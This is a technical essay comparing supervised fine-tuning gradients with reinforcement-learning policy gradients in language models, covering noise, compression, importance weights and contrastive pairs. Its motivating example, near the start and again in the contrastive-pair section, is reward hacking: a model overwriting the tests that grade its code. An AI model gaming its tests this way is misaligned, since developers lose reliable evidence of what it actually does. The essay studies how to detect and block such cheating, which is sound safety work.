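# Do gradients from curated demonstrations match the gradients a model receives in its own reinforcement learning?

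## The two kinds of gradient and how to compare them

A large language model learns through small changes to its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. A training program chooses each change by computing a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a small step raises some quantity fastest. After pretraining on general text, developers mostly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply finished answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods yield gradients over the same parameters, and several AI safety techniques use a gradient from supplied text to predict, trace or control what RL will do.

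Suppose a developer expects that a model in RL on programming tasks will learn to cheat, for example by overwriting the tests that grade its code. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The developer writes twenty examples of cheating code, computes the gradient that would make the model more likely to write them, and wants to remove that direction from every RL update. This can prevent the cheating only if RL also changes the parameters along that direction. If RL produces the same behaviour by changing the parameters in some other way, removing the direction has little effect and the model learns to cheat anyway.

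### Imitation with weights

Write x for a prompt, y for a completion, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that completion. A step along the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log π(y | x), makes the completion more likely. A demonstration is a fixed completion that a person, a stronger model or a script wrote. SFT follows the demonstration gradient:

demonstration gradient = average over demonstrations of ∇ log π(y | x)

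A rollout is a completion that the model samples itself during RL. Its reward r(x, y) is its score, often 1 for code that passes the tests and 0 for code that fails. RL tries to raise the expected reward, and the gradient of that quantity is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model that acts):

policy gradient = average over the model's own completions of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

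Nobody can average over every possible completion, so the training program samples a batch of rollouts and averages over those.

The gradients for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both contain ∇ log π, the gradient of the log-probability the model assigns to a text. Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* describe the policy gradient as an imitation gradient weighted by reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes every common training method by its source of text and its coefficient on ∇ log π, which is always 1 for SFT. Apart from stabilizers such as limits on the size of an update, the two gradients can therefore differ only in who wrote the text and how much each piece of text counts.

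Raw rewards work poorly as weights. In an example from the Stanford slides, a simulated robot learning to walk is rewarded for its forward speed. Falling on its face earns a positive reward, so the update encourages falling. Subtracting a baseline, usually the average reward, fixes this. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the baseline. The subtraction can greatly reduce noise without changing the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own completions.

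Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method for language models, takes its baseline from a group of rollouts for the same prompt:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO gradient = sum over rollouts of advantage × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

If 4 of 16 rollouts pass the tests, each of the four gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the other twelve gets about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass/fail rewards, this division changes the length of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction.

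Suppose every completion's gradient consists of a part shared by anything that looks like a Python answer and a part of its own. Averaging gradients over demonstrations keeps the shared part, whereas RL cancels it because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives this contrast under a similar assumption, with SFT gradients from different tasks keeping a dominant shared direction that GRPO gradients lose. The gradient of the developer's twenty cheating programs may therefore consist largely of "write Python in this format", a direction RL does not push in when honest and cheating rollouts share the format. Subtracting the gradient of an honest answer to the same prompt, which forms a contrastive pair with the cheating one, should remove most of this shared part.

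Text is on-policy if the current model sampled it and off-policy if it came from anything else, such as an older checkpoint, a teacher model, or a person. The basic policy gradient needs fresh on-policy rollouts for each step. Demonstrations are off-policy. An importance weight (the completion's probability under the current model divided by its probability under its source) can correct for this in principle, but the model may give a hand-written cheat almost no probability. If a cheat never appears in the RL rollouts, it adds no term to the batch gradient.

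### Three meanings of "match"

A claim that demonstration gradients match policy gradients can mean that their average directions agree. It can also mean that the demonstration gradient ranks individual rollouts correctly, so that the rollouts whose gradients agree with it most are the ones that cheat, or that blocking its direction stops the model from cheating. Published methods rely on different versions of the claim. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) relies on ranking, since it gives extra reward to correct rollouts whose gradients align with an anchor gradient. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes an intervention that keeps RL gradients inside a subspace taken from clean examples.

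Any of these can hold while the others fail. For example, if every cheating rollout has a cosine of 0.03 with the demonstration gradient and every honest rollout has a cosine of zero, the cosine ranks every cheating rollout above every honest one. But the average policy gradient can still be almost perpendicular to the demonstration gradient if the model is mostly learning better algorithms and tidier formatting at that point in RL.

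Gradients can agree on average without giving a usable ranking of problems, because a score from a few rollouts can be mostly noise. Yang and colleagues rank training problems by the cosine between each problem's policy gradient and the gradient from a trusted validation set. In their standard setting, each training problem's gradient comes from only 16 rollouts, so its score depends partly on which completions the model happened to sample.

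Agreement between gradients at each step also doesn't guarantee the same training outcome. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared two rewards on the same rollouts: one for giving the correct answer to a maths problem, and one for giving the most common answer in the group. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine between the two expected gradients was 1, within error, on all five models they measured, which ranged from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each reward. By step 20, its accuracy on a standard maths test, taking the majority of 64 answers, had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with the majority reward and to 0.845 with the correct-answer reward. The runs were short, with at most two seeds per reward, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

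An intervention can also succeed even if the gradients don't match, because most constraints on the updates slow learning, including learning to cheat. To control for this, the experimenter builds a placebo direction in the same way from irrelevant examples. If blocking the placebo delays cheating just as long, the delay did not depend on the content of the twenty cheating programs.

### How large a cosine to expect

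The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In high dimensions, even a small cosine can be well above chance. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random vector each averages 1/d. Two unrelated vectors therefore typically have a cosine of roughly ±1/√d. For d = 65,536, a common size for compressed gradients, that is about ±0.004, so a cosine of 0.02 is about five times the typical chance magnitude.

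That calculation assumes that vectors are spread evenly over all their dimensions, but gradients are not. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), which studies a less common type of language model on arithmetic puzzles, more than 90% of each gradient's squared length lay in 1% of the coordinates. Two random vectors confined to the same 1% of coordinates have a typical cosine ten times larger than 1/√d. *SALT* (2026) finds that rollout gradients have low-rank structure across several model families, meaning that a few directions account for much of their variation. What all Python answers have in common raises cosines further.

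For these reasons 1/√d is too lenient a standard, and a measured baseline is better. Wilson and colleagues measured one on the 4-billion-parameter model. When the reward was for correct answers, gradients from different prompts had a mean cosine of 0.022 (on prompts where the model's majority answer was right). When the same rollouts were given random numbers as rewards, the mean was 0.0003. The gradients for correct answers therefore shared a real direction, with a mean cosine about seventy times the baseline. For a direction built from demonstrations, the placebo serves as the baseline.

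### The ceiling that noise sets

Chance puts a floor under the cosines worth discussing. Sampling noise puts a ceiling over them, often a low one. Treat the gradient from one batch of rollouts as the true policy gradient g plus a random error whose squared length is k times that of g. Two independent batches have g in common and nothing else, so their cosine is about

c = 1 / (1 + k)

The cosine between one batch's gradient and g is about 1/√(1 + k), or √c, where c is the cosine between two batches. If two batches have a cosine of 0.04 with each other, a noiseless direction perfectly aligned with g will have a cosine of only about 0.2 with either one.

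A reported cosine of 0.15 between a demonstration gradient and a batch of rollouts could therefore be three quarters of the maximum observable value. With c = 0.8, the ceiling would be 0.89, and the same 0.15 would mean that the two gradients are largely unrelated. Without the rollout-to-rollout agreement, a reader can't tell which of these cases a low cosine reflects.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a more general version. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

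a / √(1 + ν/B)

where a is the cosine that would remain with unlimited data and ν, the noise scale, is the variance of a single rollout's gradient relative to the squared length of the mean. More rollouts shrink ν/B but can't lift the result above a. They tested the formula on small simulated control tasks, where they could afford about two million trajectories for a reference gradient, and the median error was 0.003 on one task and 0.015 on the other. They did not repeat the test on language models. In the harder task, a running robot, the noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200, so longer rollouts may need much larger batches before a comparison is worth making.

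Policy gradients have long been known to be noisy. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly estimated the gradient for one fixed policy in simulated robot tasks, using fresh rollouts each time. At the batch sizes used then, the estimates agreed poorly and sometimes had zero or even negative correlation, although the agents kept improving. Estimates agree better for current language models, which are trained with large batches. Wilson and colleagues split their prompts into two halves, with 16 rollouts per prompt, and found cosines between the two halves' gradients from 0.37 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.84 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The corresponding ceilings are 0.61 and 0.92. The cosine can also change during training. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it began at about 0.65, dropped to about 0.27 at step 10 and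 was back at 0.66 by step 20. Wilson and colleagues have no explanation for the dip.

A single prompt's gradient aligns much less closely with the direction that all the prompts share. The mean cosine between prompts is 0.022, which by the square-root rule implies that one prompt's gradient has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the shared direction. A single rollout's gradient will usually have a lower cosine still. These low cosines explain the trouble with rankings.

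Demonstrations also add noise, since twenty examples are a small sample of all the cheating code one could write. Wilson and colleagues use a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. They divide the observed cosine by √(YZ), where Y and Z are the split-half agreements for the demonstrations and the rollouts. If two sets of ten demonstrations agree at 0.5, two batches of rollouts agree at 0.04, and the cosine between demonstrations and rollouts is 0.03, the corrected value is 0.03/√0.02, or about 0.21, though I would be wary of it.

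Wilson and colleagues do not report the corrected figure when the split-half agreement of the reward under test falls below 0.3, because the figure is unstable below that level. For an agreement of 0.04, the remedy is to collect more rollouts.

If both halves of the rollouts come from the same prompts, their gradients will also agree more than they would on new prompts. *BPPO* (2026) reports that two correct rollouts for the same prompt have much more similar gradients than rollouts for different prompts, and so do two incorrect ones. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of rollouts, taking eight from each prompt gives a noisier policy gradient than taking one from each of eight times as many prompts.

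A gradient can agree closely between halves and still be wrong. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correctness labels at random, the corrected cosine with the true-label gradient stayed at 1 within error. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, because the errors shifted the gradient in the same direction on every prompt and more data could not average them out.

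### Compressed gradients and Adam's steps

Measurements like these require many gradients at once, and for a 4-billion-parameter model, one gradient at 32-bit precision takes 16 gigabytes. A batch of 4,096 rollouts would take about 65 terabytes. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa treats storage as the main obstacle to such studies. The common solution is random projection. In one form, the count sketch, a hash function assigns each parameter to one of 65,536 buckets and gives it a random sign, and the program adds up the signed gradient entries in each bucket. Products between different parameters in the same bucket tend to cancel, so the sketches approximately preserve inner products and cosines. The whole batch then fits in about one gigabyte. Wilson and colleagues found that cosines from such sketches came within 0.004 of the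 exact ones. Because the policy gradient is a weighted sum over rollouts, they could also store one sketch per rollout and recombine the sketches under any reward.

The way gradients are compressed can invalidate a result. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) notes that a further projection to 128 dimensions would add noise of about 0.09 to each cosine, comparable to the signal. An earlier version of its code kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 rows of the token embedding table and none of the tokens that mattered to the experiment.

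The update made in training can also point in a different direction from the gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divide the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with small gradients therefore move about as far as parameters with large ones. On the first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. If 1% of a gradient's coordinates contain 90% of its squared length, the cosine between the gradient and its first Adam step is at most about 0.41.

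Filtering a direction out of the gradient doesn't guarantee that the update has no component along it, so a developer who wants to block that direction may have to filter the optimizer's step itself. For example, if a model has two parameters and a gradient of (3, 1), the gradient has no component along (1, −3), and a filter against that direction would leave it unchanged. But Adam's first step goes along (1, 1), which does have a component along (1, −3).

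A finished training run adds up many gradient steps, each computed at different parameters, so comparing total weight changes is different from comparing gradients at one checkpoint. *GRRR* (2026) compares the rotations that SFT and RL produce in a model's weight matrices. When RL followed SFT, the rotations were nearly perpendicular. When both started separately from the same base model, the rotations were substantially more aligned. The starting point alone can change the result, which is a reason to compute the demonstration gradient and the policy gradient at the same checkpoint.

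## When a demonstration and a rollout give the same gradient

Even if a developer computes both gradients at the same checkpoint, with enough data to average out the noise, the gradients can differ because their text may come from different sources and be weighted differently. For a simple model, one can work out exactly when these differences cancel.

### The condition for equality

Fix one prompt, and write q(y) for the probability that the demonstrator produces completion y. Both gradients are weighted sums of the same vectors ∇ log π(y), which statisticians call score functions:

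demonstration gradient = Σ q(y) · ∇ log π(y)

policy gradient = Σ π(y) · A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The sums run over every possible completion y, and A(y) is the advantage, here the reward of y minus the model's average reward on the prompt. SFT weights each completion by how often the demonstrator writes it, while RL weights it by how often the model writes it, multiplied by its advantage.

These weights can differ and still give the same direction. Score functions average to zero over the model's own completions, so adding a multiple of π(y) to the weights changes nothing. The two gradients therefore point the same way whenever

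q(y) = π(y) · (1 + c · A(y))

for some positive number c. The demonstrator has to write what the model already writes, but with the better answers more often and the worse ones less often. If the model can adjust every completion's probability independently, no other demonstrator gives an exact match.

With pass/fail rewards, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a model's own valid answers gives the same gradient, up to a scale factor, as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves this for finite samples. Suppose the model writes N answers, of which N₊ are valid. REINFORCE averages reward × ∇ log π over all N. If valid answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the invalid ones contribute nothing, so the REINFORCE gradient is N₊/N times the SFT gradient on the valid ones.

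For each prompt, the expected policy gradient is the model's success rate times the SFT gradient on its correct answers. The success rate matters once there are several prompts, because relative to SFT, RL gives a prompt with 90% success nine times the weight of a prompt with 10%. A dataset with one correct answer per prompt weights both equally, so its average gradient can point in a different direction from RL's even if each prompt's gradient matches perfectly. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) does the opposite of RL and gives more weight to prompts with lower success rates. It treats SFT as RL with a baseline of zero, which gives every demonstration the same maximal advantage, and then subtracts the model's current success rate. A demonstration for the 90% prompt then gets an advantage of 0.1, and one for the 10% prompt gets 0.9.

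The equality also holds only while the answers come from the current model. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, then fine-tuned it on the roughly 140,000 correct answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 24.0%, while GRPO reached 32.0%. The fixed answers were no longer on-policy after the first updates, whereas GRPO kept sampling new ones. The two runs also used very different learning rates, so the outdated answers may not explain the whole gap.

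The experiments by Corrêa and colleagues also depart from their theorem. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve planning puzzles, kept only the shortest valid plan for each puzzle, pooled the plans from all earlier rounds, and restarted from the original model each time. On a block-stacking puzzle, the number of tasks solved rose from 52 to 154 out of 1,000 after five rounds. Without this selection, it reached only 79. Even that gain needs explaining, because unselected text from the model's own distribution has an expected gradient of zero. It may have come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likelier words, so the text didn't quite come from the distribution that SFT was training.

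### A model with three answers

Take a model that can give three answers to a question: A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. A is wrong, while B and C are right. The model's parameters are three logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. The average reward is 0.30, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.70 and the wrong one has −0.30. On the logits, the policy gradient is simply probability times advantage:

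(0.70 × −0.30, 0.25 × 0.70, 0.05 × 0.70) = (−0.21, 0.175, 0.035)

The demonstration gradient for a single answer is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, minus the current probabilities.

| Demonstrations | Gradient on the logits of A, B, C | Cosine with the policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | (−0.70, 0.75, −0.05) | 0.98 |
| C | (−0.70, −0.25, 0.95) | 0.41 |
| B and C, plain average | (−0.70, 0.25, 0.45) | 0.86 |
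| B and C, weighted by π | (−0.70, 0.583, 0.117) | 1 |

The demonstration of C agrees poorly with the RL gradient, even though C is correct, because it lowers the probability of B, which is also correct. SFT takes probability from every answer other than the demonstrated one, in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. RL raises the probability of both correct answers, and raises B's faster because the model produces B more often.

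Multiplying C's gradient by 0.05 or 20 changes its length but not its direction, so the cosine stays at 0.41. Weighting can improve the direction only when there are several demonstrations to average, as in the last two rows of the table.

In a real network, gradients on the logits pass through many layers before they reach the parameters. Proportional gradients stay proportional, so the exact match in the last row also holds for the parameter gradients, but the other cosines can rise or fall.

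Corrêa and colleagues also analyse training sets that mix the model's own valid answers with valid answers from another source. If a share λ comes from a source with probabilities π_β, SFT acts like RL with this effective reward for valid answers:

(1 − λ) + λ · π_β(y) / π(y)

Their proof omits a constant factor from the second term, the model's success rate divided by the source's. Suppose that half of the training set comes from a teacher who always answers C, which makes this constant 0.30. B's effective reward is then 0.5, and C's is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 20 = 3.5. (Without the constant, C's would be 10.5.) C's effective reward is seven times B's, although their real rewards are equal, and the cosine between the training set's gradient and the policy gradient falls from 1 to 0.79.

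### SFT as RL with an exact-match reward

Any demonstration gradient can be rewritten as a policy gradient for some reward. Wu and colleagues start from a single demonstration y* and multiply and divide by π:

∇ log π(y*) = Σ π(y) · (1[y = y*] / π(y)) · ∇ log π(y)

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if y is exactly the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side averages over the model's own completions, rewarding only a word-for-word match and multiplying that reward by 1/π(y).

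If a model gives each token of a 200-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the model would need about 1.4 billion rollouts, on average, to write it once. SFT trains the model as if it had written the text in one of those rollouts and the training program had counted that rollout 1.4 billion times.

The rewriting is an identity that holds for any text to which the model gives nonzero probability, including gibberish, so it can't show that a demonstration resembles the rollouts that RL rewards. The exact-match reward is also very different from a real one, since it is zero for a correct program that differs from the demonstration only in the name of one variable. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "single-path dependency".

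Both papers also attribute excessively large gradients to the factor 1/π. I think this is overstated, because the factor cancels with the probability of sampling the demonstration. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2, however unlikely the token is. The factor does mean that SFT gives full weight to a demonstration that RL would almost never sample.

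Wu and colleagues propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the SFT gradient by π(y*) to remove the factor. The result, π(y*) · ∇ log π(y*), equals ∇π(y*), the gradient of the probability itself. If a dataset contained every correct answer exactly once, these gradients would sum to the gradient of the model's success rate, which is the policy gradient for pass/fail rewards. The last row of the table shows an example with weights of 0.25 and 0.05.

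For long texts, whole-sequence probabilities are too small and too uneven to use as weights. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DFT with these weights scored 15.8%, no better than the untrained model's 15.9%. Wu and colleagues recommend multiplying each token's gradient by that token's probability instead. This version scored 31.6%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary SFT on the same 100,000 worked solutions.

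They state that DFT and SFT share a gradient direction and differ only in scale, which is true for a single token or for one demonstration with a single weight. But the token-level version of DFT gives different weights to different tokens, so it can change the direction of even one demonstration's gradient. Tokens that the model finds very unlikely contribute little to the gradient, and so do tokens it already predicts with near certainty, whose gradients are close to zero.

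When Wu and colleagues applied DFT to the model's own correct answers, accuracy reached 35.4%, above GRPO. Those answers already appear in proportion to π, so plain SFT on them gives the policy gradient at the first step. Weighting them by π again, as DFT does, moves the gradient away from the policy gradient. So higher accuracy doesn't show that DFT's gradient is closer to the policy gradient.

DFT did worse than SFT where the model had to learn new facts. On a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Similarly, if a developer uses DFT weights on demonstrations of cheating, and the model hardly ever writes such code, the demonstrations get almost no weight. The resulting gradient may accurately predict the next RL update, but it is of little use for predicting what RL will do once the model has discovered the cheat.

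In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write SFT, REINFORCE, GRPO and several other methods as one formula:

gradient = mask × advantage × ∇π(y) / reference probability

The mask switches off updates that might be unstable. For SFT, the advantage is 1 and the reference probability is the current model's own. For GRPO, the reference probability comes from the model that sampled the rollouts. Methods that mix demonstrations into RL usually don't know the demonstrator's probabilities, so they set the reference probability in the denominator to 1, which gives ∇π(y), as in DFT. The formula doesn't establish Lv and colleagues' conclusion that SFT and RL can be trained together "without intrinsic conflict". It doesn't specify where the text comes from or what its advantage is, and two terms of one objective can have opposite gradients.

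### What demonstrations leave out

A set of correct demonstrations contains no wrong answers with negative advantages. Whether this matters depends on where the demonstrations come from.

In the three-answer example, lowering the probability of the wrong answer A recovers the whole policy gradient. A's score function is (0.30, −0.25, −0.05), and multiplying it by −0.70 gives (−0.21, 0.175, 0.035). With pass/fail rewards, the average gradients of a model's right and wrong answers point in exactly opposite directions, because the average over all its answers is zero. A developer who has the model's own correct answers in the right proportions can therefore discard the wrong ones without losing information about the expected direction, although the wrong ones help reduce noise.

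Someone else's demonstration of C doesn't indicate that B is acceptable and A is not, so SFT lowers the probability of both. Gan and colleagues address this by putting one expert demonstration, three answers from a teacher model and four rollouts into a single group, scoring all eight, and computing advantages across them. The demonstration then counts only to the extent that it scores higher than the other answers. On a standard maths test, their method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 70.5%, compared with 60.7% for SFT and 66.0% for GRPO.

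Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the demonstrations matters in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct maths solutions from either a stronger 14-billion-parameter model or a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model already trained with RL. Training on the copy's solutions gave better average results on reasoning tasks outside mathematics, though still worse than RL itself. This fits the condition for equal gradients, because the copy's solutions are probably more like the original model's own output than the stronger model's solutions are.

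Another result from Hou and colleagues fits less well. They matched the number of training examples to the number of rollouts in RL by adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers to 39,000 correct ones. SFT raised the probability of all of them, whereas RL never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage. Generalization still improved to about the level of RL. They suggest that the wrong solutions contain useful intermediate steps. SFT can apparently match RL's benchmark results even when part of its training signal is opposite to RL's.

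Demonstrations also leave out the situations that the model gets itself into. Each token's gradient depends on the text before it, and in a rollout that text includes the model's own detours and mistakes. For example, the model might try an honest solution, see the tests fail, and only then overwrite them. A hand-written cheat that overwrites the tests in its first line may contain the same command, but in a context that the model never reaches, so its gradient may change the parameters differently.

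### Importance weights and long completions

Multiplying each demonstration's gradient by its reward and its importance weight, π(y)/q(y), makes the average equal the policy gradient, provided that the demonstrator has some chance of writing every completion that earns a reward. Here π(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the model and the demonstrator, respectively, produce completion y. For text written by a person, nobody knows q(y). Even when q is known, the correction becomes unreliable for long completions.

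A completion's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, give its variance under the assumption that the ratios at different positions are independent. If each ratio has variance χ², the weight of a completion with H tokens has variance

(1 + χ²)^H − 1

Suppose the two models are close, so that each token's ratio is typically within about 10% of 1 and χ² is 0.01. The variance of the weights is then 1.7 for 100 tokens, 144 for 500 tokens, and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted samples are worth n / (1 + variance) unweighted ones, so at 1,000 tokens it takes about 21,000 completions to match one on-policy rollout. A typical completion of that length gets a weight of about 0.007, while a few rare ones get very large weights that bring the average up to 1. For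 hand-written code, the ratios would usually differ from 1 by far more than 10%.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) says the whole-sequence gradient is usually intractable for this reason, even when the source is a recent copy of the same model. Limiting the weights reduces the variance but makes the correction inexact. For example, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares its method with one that reweights demonstrations but keeps every weight between 0.2 and 1.8.

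PPO and GRPO, the standard RL methods, avoid the product by weighting each token with its own ratio. This corrects for how likely the model was to choose each token given the ones before it, but not for how likely it was to reach that point. Suppose a hand-written cheat begins with a command that the model would start once in a million rollouts. After the first few tokens, the rest of the command is almost certain under any competent model, so its ratios are close to 1. Those later tokens enter the average at nearly full weight, even though the model would almost never write them. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) notes the related problem that two completions with the same opening get the same weights on those shared tokens, however differently they continue.

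Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the error this causes. Token-level weights give the exact gradient of a substitute objective, in which the current model chooses each token but the source supplies the text before and after it. The substitute differs from the true expected reward by at most

2 · A_max · (Σ ε_t)²

where A_max is the largest advantage and ε_t is the largest gap between the two models' token probabilities at position t (measured as total variation, the most by which they can disagree about any set of tokens). For 1,000 tokens with gaps of 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 · A_max. With gaps of 0.001 it is 2 · A_max, which rules out very little. Off-policy rollouts from a slightly older checkpoint may fall in the useful range, but a person's demonstrations almost certainly don't.

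Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including it. This accounts for how likely the model was to reach that point and leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which add variance. They prove that the gradient is unbiased if each token has its own correct advantage. In their experiments, however, they give every token the advantage of the final outcome, which also depends on what the source wrote after that token, so the proof doesn't fully cover the method they ran. For a fixed set of demonstrations, *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the later tokens, reducing a token's weight if the model would be unlikely to continue as the demonstration does.

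### The component that cancels in RL

Importance weights try to make demonstrations count as rollouts would. Subtraction is an alternative that needs no knowledge of q. It imitates the way GRPO cancels what a group's rollouts share, which *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* derives in two lines. In a group of G rollouts for one prompt, write each score function as the group's average S̄ plus a remainder δᵢ. The GRPO gradient is then proportional to

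Σ Aᵢ (S̄ + δᵢ) = S̄ · Σ Aᵢ + Σ Aᵢ δᵢ = Σ Aᵢ δᵢ

because the advantages sum to zero. In SFT, the average of the demonstrations' score functions remains.

For rollouts sampled exactly from π, there should be little to remove, since the score function averages to zero over everything the model might write. The group average S̄ is then only sampling noise. Demonstrations can have a large average because their author differs from the model. That average pulls the model toward the author's style, length, formatting and vocabulary as well as the behaviour the developer cares about.

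*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports the sizes of these vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 200 examples per task. The score functions had a length of about 7.1 for demonstrations and 0.1 for rollouts. The remainder δ for rollouts was about 0.01. The cosine between tasks was about 0.1 for demonstrations and 0.001 for rollouts. These figures are only orders of magnitude, and the two methods used different training data for some tasks.

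The remainder is unexpectedly small. With 16 independent rollouts from π, the group average should be about a quarter as long as a single rollout's score function, and the remainder should be nearly as long as the score function itself. Here it is about a tenth as long. The sampling settings may explain this, since a temperature of 0.6 and a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens mean that the rollouts do not come exactly from π. In that case the rollouts' score functions share a real component, which the zero-sum advantages remove.

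The paper then argues that RL gradients from different tasks must be nearly perpendicular, because the remainders are independent and average to zero. This doesn't follow, because the remainders no longer average to zero once they are multiplied by the advantages. If they did, the model would learn nothing from RL. The paper's formal result is two upper bounds, a large one for SFT and a small one for RL, and these don't determine how well the gradients align.

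The cancellation also depends on how the training program averages over tokens. Hu and colleagues show that if every token in a batch counts equally, the weights sum to the covariance between reward and length, divided by the mean length. Suppose half the rollouts pass with 800 tokens each and half fail with 1,200. Passing tokens then have a total weight of 0.2 and failing tokens −0.3, so a component shared by every token keeps a net weight of −0.1. When they switched one run to this averaging, responses grew until 45.3% hit the length limit. Averaging within each rollout first makes such components cancel again. But a component of fixed size, such as an identical first line, then counts for less in longer rollouts and no longer cancels exactly.

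The choice of baseline also affects the gradient. Hu and colleagues sample one rollout per prompt and subtract the batch's average reward from each rollout's reward. This removes the part of the reward that all prompts share but leaves the part specific to each prompt.

### Why contrastive pairs should compare better

For pass/fail rewards, and without the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO gradient for one prompt can be rearranged as

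p(1 − p) × (average ∇ log π of passing rollouts − average ∇ log π of failing rollouts)

where p is the share of rollouts that pass. The policy gradient is therefore already an average over contrastive pairs, each consisting of a passing rollout minus a failing one. Subtracting one demonstration's gradient from another's has the same form, which is the main reason to expect pairs to agree better with RL than raw demonstrations do.

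In the three-answer example, subtracting the wrong answer A raises the cosine with the policy gradient from 0.98 to 0.99 for B, from 0.41 to 0.63 for C, and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the plain average of B and C. The improvement is largest for C, the unlikely answer. Subtracting A still doesn't reproduce the policy gradient, because the weights on B and C remain wrong.

A pair of examples helps only if their gradients contain equal amounts of the component that the developer wants to remove. Both examples should answer the same prompt, in the same format and at similar length, and preferably come from the same author. If the gradient lengths that *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* measured are typical, pairing a hand-written cheat with an honest rollout from the model would subtract a vector of length 0.1 from one of length 7.1 and leave the demonstration gradient almost unchanged.

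The two members of the pair must also receive different rewards. Suppose B is an honest solution, C is a cheat, and both pass the tests. The direction from B to C is (0, −1, 1), and its cosine with the policy gradient is −0.36. RL is moving the model toward the honest solution at this point because the model writes it more often. If the cheat is paired instead with A, an honest attempt that fails, the direction from A to C has a cosine of 0.63. A contrastive pair of cheating and honest code should therefore predict RL best on problems that the model can't yet solve honestly.

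## Reusing the model's own earlier rollouts

Rollouts that the same model sampled earlier in training should come closer to giving the policy gradient than any other fixed text a developer could use. They share the current prompts, format and much of the current style, and the training program can compute importance weights because it has the older model's probability for every token. The remaining problem is staleness, because the model has changed since it sampled them.

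Sampling text takes most of the compute in RL for language models, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). Many systems therefore train on slightly stale rollouts while they generate new ones. CROPI, an October 2025 method for choosing training problems, keeps using much older rollouts, from before training began.

### Choosing problems with old rollouts

Suppose one training step moves the parameters a small distance η along gᵢ, the policy gradient for problem i. To first order, the expected reward on a validation set changes by

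η · ⟨g_val, gᵢ⟩

where g_val is the policy gradient on the validation set. Problems whose gradients align with g_val should therefore help most. CROPI ranks problems by this alignment, measured as a cosine, and trains on the top 10%. Yang and colleagues rank problems in much the same way, but CROPI avoids sampling new rollouts for each ranking.

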